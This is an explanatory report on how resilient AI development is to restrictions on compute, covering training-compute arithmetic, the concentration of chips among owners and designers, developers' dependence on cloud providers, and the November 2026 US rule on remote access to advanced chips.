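# How resilient is AI development to restrictions on access to compute?

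## What compute is, how developers get it, and what resilience means here

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, or the amount of calculation they do with it. Large models need a great deal of compute, and many of the companies that build them rent it from cloud providers, which run the data centres. Some researchers therefore regard cloud providers as a good place to enforce rules on AI. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that providers record how much compute their largest customers use, verify who those customers are, and in some cases refuse to serve those who break the rules. How much a refusal would set a developer back depends on its alternatives. It might find another provider, build a data centre, buy a different make of chip, combine machines from many owners over the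 internet, or get the same result with less calculation.

### Chips, clusters and the work they do

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic inside AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and the Chinese company Huawei sells the Ascend. One arithmetic operation on decimal numbers is a FLOP, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can do per second. Nvidia's H100 peaks at about 989 trillion (9.89 × 10^14) FLOP per second when it works with 16-bit numbers. Analysts usually measure mixed stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total speed. United States export rules use another unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16,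 or roughly 15,800.

Training produces a model, which consists of numbers called parameters, often many billions of them, that determine how it responds to an input. In training, the chips run text through the model in short pieces called tokens (a word or part of a word), compare the model's prediction of each next token with the real text, and adjust the parameters slightly. A single chip would need decades to train a large model, so developers use a cluster, which is many AI chips in one place with links fast enough for all of them to share their adjustments during training. Heim and colleagues describe data centres that house tens of thousands of such chips.

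After training a model, the developer has to run it for users, which is called inference. A single answer takes very little compute, but a popular service produces an enormous number of them. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference, serving around a billion users, and about half for research and development.

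Research and development involves much more than training the models that developers release. It also includes testing ideas at small and medium scale, generating artificial training data, and training models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, that had disclosed their spending when they went public. Final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, 12% of Z.ai's and 23% of MiniMax's. These estimates cover only three companies, have wide error bars, and measure spending rather than FLOP. Still, the share was small at all three, so a rule that covers only final training runs would cover a small part of what a developer does with its chips.

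### How much a training run takes

A rule of thumb gives the size of a training run from two numbers:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The rule goes back to OpenAI's paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). *ScAn-Bench* (2026) gives the usual explanation for the factor of 6. The forward pass, in which the model processes the text, takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token (one multiplication and one addition). The backward pass, which calculates how to correct the parameters, takes about 4 more.

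For a model with 70 billion parameters and one trillion training tokens, the rule gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) lists 6.88 × 10^23 FLOP for 67 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens, close to the 6.83 × 10^23 that the rule gives.

The rule needs some care in use. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these *Hugging Carbon* (2026) counts only the active ones. The rule also leaves out computation that grows with the length of the text the model handles at once. This was small enough to ignore for the models studied in the 2020 paper. The rule alone also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores. For this stage, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*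 (2026) counts two forward passes over the generated tokens plus an ordinary training step, for a total of about 10 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6.

To get from FLOP to chips and money one has to know utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a run actually achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Denain and Wu divide a run's FLOP by peak speed times utilisation to get GPU-hours, then multiply by an hourly price. They assume 15 to 35% utilisation for ordinary training on the H800, a variant of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower links and memory, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. On those assumptions the 70-billion-parameter run needs between 340,000 and 790,000 GPU-hours and costs between $0.5 million and $2.4 million. The time depends on how many chips share the job:

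| Chips with an H100's peak speed | Time for 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP (35% to 15% utilisation) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38 to 90 years |
| 16 | 2.4 to 5.6 years |
| 1,000 | 14 to 33 days |
| 10,000 | 1.4 to 3.3 days |

The table assumes that utilisation stays the same as the cluster grows, which favours the bigger clusters. This is a small run by the standards of the leading developers. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's final training runs of 2024 cost about $500 million.

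The same arithmetic shows why inference uses so much compute. Generating a token requires only the forward pass, which takes about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter model. After three trillion tokens of output, the model has used as much compute for inference as it did for training. A service with a billion users, each generating a thousand tokens a day, would reach that total in three days.

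### Owning, contracting and renting by the hour

A developer that wants full control can own its data centre, but building one is slow and expensive. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), puts the typical time from project approval to running chips at 24 months in the United States and 42 in Germany, excluding early work on land and planning. In its financial model of a 100-megawatt American site, each year of delay reduces the site's lifetime value of roughly $10 billion by about $550 million. Chips and servers make up most of the capital cost, and owners replace them every three to six years, so a developer that no longer needs a cloud provider still depends on the chip seller.

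The second route is a long contract with a cloud provider. CoreWeave, an American company that mainly rents out AI chips, reported in its *2025 Annual Report* that customers had committed to $66.8 billion of future business, up from $15 billion a year before. The average contract had lengthened from four years to five. The term generally starts on a fixed date or when CoreWeave delivers the capacity, so a developer may sign before the machines are installed. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and depend on cloud providers, and MiniMax rents all of its research compute.

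Developers can also rent by the hour. This market is now orderly enough that S&P Global Energy, a publisher of commodity prices, announced daily price assessments in late 2026 for four Nvidia GPU models in the United States, in dollars per GPU-hour. It prices on-demand service separately from interruptible service, which the provider may take back at short notice. Hourly rental suits experiments and modest training runs, but a developer that relies on it has no guarantee of finding a provider with a thousand linked chips free for a month.

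### Four kinds of restriction

"Restricting compute" can mean at least four different things, and a developer's way round one of them may be useless against another.

A restriction on chip sales controls who may take possession of the hardware. The United States has applied one to advanced chips since October 2022 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). A government can ban sales outright, or it can require a licence and then refuse nearly every application or judge each one separately. A sales restriction does not by itself stop a developer from renting chips it cannot buy, because the chips stay in the provider's building and the developer uses them over a network.

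That use is called remote access, and a restriction on renting to certain customers blocks it for them. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that American regulators had earlier treated selling computing capacity as outside export law, since the provider ships nothing to the user. A rule they issued in November 2026 departs from that view for some foreign customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the threshold is access to more than 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s. Because a rental restriction depends on who the customer is, the same job on the same chips is lawful for one company and unlawful for another. The obvious responses are to find a provider the rule doesn't cover, hide one's identity, or buy chips.

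Proposals for international agreements on AI cover chip sales more often than cloud rental. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals and found that three included export controls on AI chips and one included a limit on cloud access for outsiders.

A restriction on the size of a job applies to everybody. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes prohibiting any training run above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. The 70-billion-parameter run, at 4.2 × 10^23, would need approval. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the paper's estimate, would have been illegal to train. Developers can't avoid such a cap by switching providers if every provider enforces it. Training methods that achieve the same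 result with fewer FLOP would help them a great deal, so the proposal also restricts research into better methods.

A restriction can limit the speed of computation as well as total compute. Scher and colleagues would prohibit clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. On the largest cluster allowed, the example run in the table above would take an evader two to six years. A speed limit therefore also limits the size of a job for an evader who cannot wait that long, provided that they cannot combine several small clusters.

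The broadest kind of restriction covers all large-scale use of compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which states move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres and send new chips only there. The paper starts with limits on training but argues that if catastrophically dangerous models existed, inference would need monitoring too, down to small clusters able to run such a model. Research experiments and service to users would then both come under control, whereas a cap on training runs alone would leave a developer free to sell its existing models and run any number of small experiments. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests enforcing a global limit on training either through access to infrastructure or through controls in the hardware. Hardware controls would also bind a developer that owns its data centre, while a rule on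 cloud providers might not.

### What it would mean to be resilient

People who argue about whether AI development could survive a restriction often have different outcomes in mind. Resilience involves three separate questions about a particular developer under a particular rule. Can it still train and run useful models? Can it maintain its current compute, maximum model size and level of service? And can it keep growing as fast as rivals that face no restriction?

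Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, for example, had access to 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. If a rule had frozen the total at the end of 2024, the company could certainly have kept working. On paper, 386,000 chips would finish the 70-billion-parameter run in an hour or two. It could also have kept working at the same level, at least until the chips wore out. But a rival that grew as OpenAI actually did would have had four and a half times as much compute within a year. Half of OpenAI's actual compute at the end of 2025 was more than twice the frozen total, so without inference that needed much less compute, the company could hardly have served its new users and kept up its research.

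The answers would be worse under a rule that cancelled the rental contracts outright, and the second answer would immediately become "no" for a company that owns almost no hardware.

The question about growth is the hardest to settle by counting chips, because progress also depends on algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. A developer that gets no new chips can still release a better model next year. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how scarcity pushes poorer developers to try risky ideas for saving compute that a richer company might not want to try in an enormous training run. But testing whether a new method still works at scale also takes compute, and the richer company can run more of these tests.

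## How concentrated frontier-scale compute is

A rule on cloud providers covers only the chips they control. The larger the share of the world's AI chips that a few companies own, the more compute a government can cover by regulating those companies, and the fewer alternatives a developer has if they turn it away.

### The world stock of AI chips

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some were not yet running, because chips spend weeks or months in server factories, in transit and awaiting installation. If the delay averages one quarter, about 16 million were running; if two, about 12 million. An older count, in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), gave 15.7 million for Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips.

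The total has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The stock tripled in 2025, so that year added about 13 million H100-equivalents. At 2.5 times that rate, 2026 would add some 33 million and take the total past 50 million, though actual sales could be well above or below this extrapolation. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google with its TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a tenth of everything the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

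### How the estimates are made

Chip companies don't consistently disclose how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. For Nvidia, it starts with reported revenue from computing hardware, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. It splits that revenue among chip models using Nvidia's comments on its earnings, then divides each model's share by an estimated price to get the number of chips. Epoch AI's table of sales lists an estimated 422,000 H100s and H200s for the last quarter of 2023, at about $25,000 each, with a 90% range of 356,000 to 501,000.

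Epoch AI converts other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds with 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Google's TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100s. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export limits, counts as 0.15. A chip's real performance also depends on factors such as its memory and software.

The high end of most ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is about twice the low end. The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia's chips and least reliable for Amazon's Trainium chips. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, Epoch AI estimated that two Amazon sites had 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026 and guessed that this was about half of all those in use, which implies a total of about 2.6 million. Amazon's own figure for early 2026 was 1.4 million. Differences between chips delivered and chips installed might explain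 part of the gap, but the estimate for a single type of chip could clearly be off by nearly a factor of two.

The count also leaves out chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of such chips passing through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. At $25,000 each, $3 billion would buy 120,000 H100s. That is well under 1% of the world stock, so smuggling on that scale hardly affects the total.

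Shares are probably more reliable than totals. If Epoch AI has overestimated Nvidia's sales, it has overestimated the holdings of everyone who buys from Nvidia, so their ranking may not change.

### Five owners, five designers

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies are hyperscalers, the few largest owners of data centres. Google had about a quarter of the total, or some 5 million H100-equivalents, and Meta had a little over 2 million. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together had roughly 35%. The other owners include SpaceX, Chinese companies, and neoclouds, which are smaller AI cloud providers such as CoreWeave. Epoch AI has not been able to break down a good part of this remainder by owner.

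Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company, which is the right choice for judging a rule on cloud providers. But the five companies keep much of their compute for their own use. Meta had no cloud business in 2025, and about half of Google's AI compute stayed outside Google Cloud. Excluding Meta's chips and Google's in-house half lowers the five companies' share of the world stock from 71% to just under half, and Microsoft and Amazon use some of that themselves. A rule confined to rental would therefore miss a large part of the compute that these companies own. Ownership figures also understate how much compute Microsoft controls, because it rents chips from neoclouds and passes them on to its own customers.

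Chip design is about as concentrated as ownership. Voronoi's *Ranked*, which uses the same H100-equivalent measure, gives these shipments for the last quarter of 2025:

| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

### Many sites, in several countries

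Individual sites hold a much smaller share. The largest at the end of 2025 was Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, with about 470,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's records. That was 2.4% of all the chips sold, or 3% of those running if installation takes three months. By November 2026 the largest was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI had projected about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for it in July, which would again be around 3% of the extrapolated stock at that time. The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, only slightly faster than the total stock.

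Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a database of 86 sites that together hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Although these aren't necessarily the 86 largest sites, compute appears much less concentrated by site than by owner, since five companies own 71% of it. An authority would have to visit many buildings to inspect the machines, but it could get most of the records of who rents them by writing to a few companies.

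The stock is harder to divide by country than by company, because Epoch AI assigns chips to companies and doesn't estimate where they all are. All five hyperscalers are American, so American companies own at least 71% of the stock, or about 74% with SpaceX included, but some of their data centres are abroad. Most chips that Chinese companies own are probably in China, but those companies also rent capacity in other countries.

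The site records show that compute can be located in one country and owned by a company from another. In spring 2026, the largest site outside the United States in Epoch AI's database was DayOne's in Nusajaya, Malaysia, with about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, China, had 130,000. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. The database covers less than half of world compute, so these figures can't be used to calculate national shares.

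### Which developers own and which rent

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the compute of the five American developers that probably have the most. The ranges in the table are 90% intervals.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Owner of most of the chips | Main outside providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19) | Cloud providers | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
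| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55) | Parent company | SpaceX, from October 2026 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72) | Cloud providers | Amazon, Google; in 2026 also SpaceX and CoreWeave |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61 to 1.64) | Parent company | CoreWeave, Google, Oracle, Nebius |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million (0.59 to 0.79) | Parent company | Oracle |

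The quality of the evidence varies by row. OpenAI disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converts that into chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gives 1.64 million chips, close to the figure in the table. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000. The Anthropic figure rests mainly on an estimate of 1.4 gigawatts in a leaked OpenAI memo, and OpenAI had reasons to understate a rival's capacity. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the main uncertainty is how the parent company divides its chips between the AI laboratory and other work, such as choosing which advertisements to show.

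OpenAI rents compute mostly on long contracts, including $22 billion worth signed with CoreWeave in 2025. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic planned to spend around $6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025.

The companies with their own data centres have begun to rent compute as well. Meta signed a $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave that runs to the end of 2031, and another with Google worth $10 billion over six years. Google, the largest owner, agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October 2026. A rule that stopped companies from renting compute would slow the growth of Google and Meta but leave them most of the compute they have, while OpenAI and Anthropic would lose nearly all of theirs.

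Many of the companies that rent out compute also compete with their customers. Google rents chips to Anthropic and Meta, and SpaceX rents to Anthropic and Google while it trains its own models. So a developer can lose a provider for commercial reasons as well as regulatory ones.

Epoch AI's estimates don't cover smaller developers, such as the French company Mistral, or academic groups. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) provides some indirect evidence about academics by counting the chips that open research papers mention. Nvidia's chips are mentioned far more than any others. In 2026, Apple had 998 mentions, AMD 472 and Huawei's Ascend 910 213. These counts don't show who supplies the machines, but they suggest that a research group cut off from Nvidia would have to stop using the hardware that most of its field uses. Work that fits on an Apple computer, however,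 needs no cloud provider.

### Removing Anthropic's providers

A developer's exposure to compute restrictions depends on how its capacity is spread across its providers. Anthropic is a good example because Epoch AI can trace much of its compute to particular sites.

At the end of 2025, Anthropic used two large Amazon campuses: New Carlisle, with 470,000 H100-equivalents, and a site in Madison County, Mississippi, with about 210,000. Without them, Anthropic would have kept 510,000 of its estimated 1.19 million H100-equivalents, or 43%. Its exclusive use of the Mississippi site is likely but less certain. If it had no chips there, it would have kept 61%. Anthropic also rented chips at other Amazon sites, and losing those too would lower both percentages.

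By June 2026 Anthropic had more providers. Epoch AI's site records list about 1,070,000 H100-equivalents at three Amazon sites, 280,000 at Colossus 1, and 110,000 at Lake Mariner, a site that belongs to the neocloud Fluidstack and that Anthropic shares with another customer. Anthropic also rents TPUs from Google, but nobody has published a number. As a stand-in, suppose that the roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI could not place at a large site at the end of 2025 were all Google's and that the number had not changed. Then:

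| Providers that Anthropic keeps | H100-equivalents | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,960,000 | 100% |
| All except Amazon | 890,000 | 45% |
| All except Amazon, Google and SpaceX | 110,000 | 6% |

The stand-in for Google is the weakest part of this estimate. Without Amazon, Anthropic would have 34% of its compute left if its total at the end of 2025 was at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, and 57% if it was at the top. The table also omits Anthropic's part of Colossus 2, its rentals from CoreWeave and whatever Google added in 2026. Counting CoreWeave would raise the figure in the last row. But some of the 500,000 were surely Amazon's, so the figure in the middle row is too high.

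Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had about 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. If Anthropic lost its largest provider, it would have 890,000 left, a level it passed during 2025, so the loss would undo less than two years of growth, and perhaps only one. With 110,000 left, it would have about half of what it had at the end of 2024, and roughly what OpenAI had at the end of 2023. Developers trained useful models with that much compute, but Anthropic could not serve its present customers with it, let alone keep up its research as well.

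The remaining chips would also be of different kinds. Amazon's Trainium chips made up about half of Anthropic's capacity by electrical power at the end of 2025, and Nvidia GPUs and TPUs made up the rest. Anthropic already runs its models on all three, so it would not have to adapt them from scratch. A developer with only one kind of chip would have a harder time adapting.

Amazon also depends on Anthropic. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic may have used around 58% of all Trainium2 capacity at the end of 2025, and it is by far the largest outside customer for these chips. Amazon would find it hard to replace that demand, so it has a strong commercial reason to keep supplying Anthropic and to lobby against any government order to stop.

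### Behind the clouds

A developer that changes compute provider often still depends on the same chip designer. Hyperscalers other than Google rely mostly on Nvidia, while three quarters of Google's compute comes from TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*.

The designers in turn depend on very few manufacturers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia, AMD, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. These processors need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. Huawei, which American rules bar from using TSMC, is the main designer outside this supply chain and accounts for only about 3% of shipments.

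Moving from Nvidia GPUs to TPUs therefore protects a developer against restrictions by Nvidia, or by a cloud provider that offers only Nvidia chips, but not against a shortage or restriction at TSMC or the memory makers. Within the limits of what those manufacturers can supply, the balance between chip designers can change fast. Google's TPU shipments rose from 976,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 to about 2 million in the third quarter of 2026, partly because the newer chips are more powerful.

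Because the designers share factories, one buyer can get more chips in the short run only if others get fewer. Replacing the 1,070,000 H100-equivalents that Anthropic had at Amazon's sites would have taken nearly a quarter of everything the five designers shipped in the last three months of 2025. The five leading developers together probably used less than half of the compute running worldwide at the end of that year, but most of the rest is busy with smaller developers' models, recommendation systems and scientific work. By May 2026, GPU rental prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and Epoch AI thinks that buying by OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause. If a rule forced one of these two companies out of its contracts, that company would have to bid in the same market for chips from providers still allowed to serve it, and the chips it gave up would become available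 to its rivals.

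## How a rule on cloud providers works

A government that wants to limit the compute a developer can rent has to act through the cloud providers that own the chips. Providers know who is using which chips, and they can cut a customer off. The effect of such a rule depends on how much a provider can find out about its customers, and on which customers and how much compute the law covers.

### What a provider can see and do

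Heim and colleagues compare cloud providers with banks and airlines, which governments already rely on to enforce rules on their customers. An airline, for example, checks passengers' identities, keeps records and refuses to let some people board. Under their proposal, a cloud provider would also check identities, keep records and refuse service to some customers. In addition, it would protect its data centres against the theft of models and verify some facts about its customers' work.

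Record keeping is the easiest of these tasks, because a provider has to count chip-hours anyway to send a bill. Chip-hours also give an upper limit on a customer's FLOP. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days can perform at most about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, even at 100% utilisation. Basic data on how busy the chips were would make the estimate more accurate.

A provider can also make a rough guess at the type of work a customer is running. A large training run usually keeps many chips busy at a steady rate for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while inference for a public service rises and falls with demand. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably tell large-scale training from inference without seeing the customer's code or data, using information they mostly already have.

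A provider can't yet verify what data a model was trained on, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Further research on "confidential computing" might let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. Even distinguishing training from inference becomes less reliable when a customer has a reason to disguise its work, which Heim and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. A rule based on who the customer is and how many chips it uses is therefore easier to enforce than one based on what the chips are used for.

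The proposal covers companies that provide flexible computing capacity, but not those that only sell access to a finished model. It also covers data centres that a company runs for its own AI developers. Without that provision, it would not cover the chips that Google and Meta own and reserve for internal use.

### American law before November 2026

In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs American export controls, advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. It repeated this advice in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

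BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the first attempt to regulate the rental itself, proposed that American cloud providers verify who their foreign customers are. According to the National Law Review, providers and their foreign resellers would have to collect names, addresses, means of payment and the internet addresses from which customers log in. They would also have to identify each customer's "beneficial owners", meaning anyone who has substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25% of it. Under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, providers were also to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a highly capable model. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and BIS appears not to have issued a final version of the identification rule.

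BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was much broader and would have required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere in the world. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists the main exceptions, which covered 18 allies and partners, and purchases of up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. Large data-centre companies could have got a general authorisation to build abroad if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

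The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over rented compute, in January 2026. The bill had not become law by the time of the November rule, and it will lapse unless it is enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Chinese companies could still get access to advanced chips by renting them. Since 2023 the United States has required a licence for advanced chips going to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operates. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this still covered foreign subsidiaries (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026). But the requirement did not expressly mention chips that somebody else owned and rented out. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the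 largest importers of AI chips, partly to supply compute remotely to Chinese customers.

### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

BIS published the rule on 19 November as an "interim final rule", which applies immediately while the agency collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions on chips. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and its main provision is a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24.

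The section restricts moving the hardware but does not directly prohibit renting chips to Chinese companies. Anyone who exports covered chips, sends them from one foreign country to another or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies from restricted countries.

On its own, this would affect only new shipments, but BIS also counts a change of use as a transfer. If a data centre in Europe bought its chips for European customers and later began renting more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, the operator would need a licence, even though the chips had not moved and even if an earlier owner had imported them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that operators will therefore need a reliable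 way to measure TPP across all their customers. WilmerHale adds that foreign data centres run by American companies are not exempt.

The rule covers the advanced AI chips on the American control list, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. The National Law Review gives Nvidia's H100, H200, B200 and B300 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Export law normally doesn't apply to a foreign product if only a small share of its parts are American. But if the supplier knows of a prohibited use, that exemption is not available here, and the rule still applies to Nvidia GPUs inside a server that a foreign company built.

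**Linked data centres.** An operator must count the TPP it provides at one site or across several sites that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". A network connection between the sites is enough if they work together in this way. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear whether an operator must add together the compute of separate restricted customers. If it must, ten unrelated Chinese companies with 100 H100s each would together exceed the limit, though none would come near it alone.

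**The headquarters test.** The restricted countries are Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes. There are more than twenty, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts as restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of them, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company is covered. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, BIS also includes cases where the data centre's direct customer is unrestricted but trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them or merely provides models to it. A provider may therefore need to know whom its customers work for or supply with models.

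In export law, knowing of a prohibited use includes being aware that one is highly probable. Under the rule, BIS expects a chip seller to obtain information about the data centre's own know-your-customer checks, including whether they cover direct and indirect ownership. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use until the seller resolves the doubt. Chip sellers therefore have a strong reason to demand records from data centres, which in turn have to demand them from their customers. The law firm Katten, in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), advises operators to track compute by customer group and to write rights to audit, suspend and terminate service into their contracts.

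**Existing services.** A data centre that already provided a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, within 90 days (by 17 February 2027) if it wants to continue. Without one, it may "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule does not define "significant", although WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the same 12 million TPP. BIS will judge licence applications case by case, so the rule doesn't commit it to refusing them.

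**Recommender systems.** Compute needs no licence if a customer uses it only to rank or suggest products and content, as shopping and social media companies do. The supplier must report the arrangement, and a system that generates anything new does not qualify. Katten notes that this conflicts with the rule's preamble, where BIS writes that operators serving such systems may continue for 90 days and will then need a licence. This is the only exemption that depends on what the chips are doing, which is the hardest thing for a provider to verify.

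A separate part of the rule concerns five countries where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to prohibited users: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Covered chips going to or moving within these countries now need a licence whatever their purpose. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. According to the National Law Review, the report must name the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, the quantity, the TPP and the destination. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a further licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries.

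### How much computing fits under 12 million TPP

By the National Law Review's calculation, it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold, or five 72-GPU racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 system. The DayOne site in Malaysia had about 280,000 H100-equivalents in spring 2026, so a Chinese customer would exceed the threshold with about 0.3% of that site. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. It is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a small customer buy each year without a licence.

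How much work a customer can do below the limit depends on time as well as speed. Dividing the TPP by 16 gives the speed in 16-bit arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second

At 40% utilisation, that becomes 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second. Over ninety days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the chips would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At the 15 to 35% utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for ordinary training, the total would be 0.9 to 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast for the same TPP, could double the total.

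The table shows how long some training runs would take at the threshold. The estimate for DeepSeek-R1 is from Scher and colleagues, and the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, is from Epoch AI.

| Training run | FLOP | Time at 12 million TPP and 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| The 70-billion-parameter example | 4.2 × 10^23 | 16 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10^24 | 5 months |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | 53 years |

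Running 758 H100s for 90 days uses 1.6 million GPU-hours, which cost $2.5 million to $4.9 million at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost 100 to 200 times as much. So the threshold rules out frontier-scale training, but a restricted company could stay below it and still train a model of DeepSeek-R1's size in a few months. It could also do a lot of smaller research.

It could also run a sizeable service. Even at 10% utilisation in inference, the chips could generate about 46 billion tokens a day with the 70-billion-parameter model, enough for 46 million people to use a thousand each.

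Small rentals can still be restricted, however. BIS also takes the position that a 2023 licence requirement applies, with no minimum size, whenever a restricted company buys the chips or is the remote user of more than half of a data centre's total compute.

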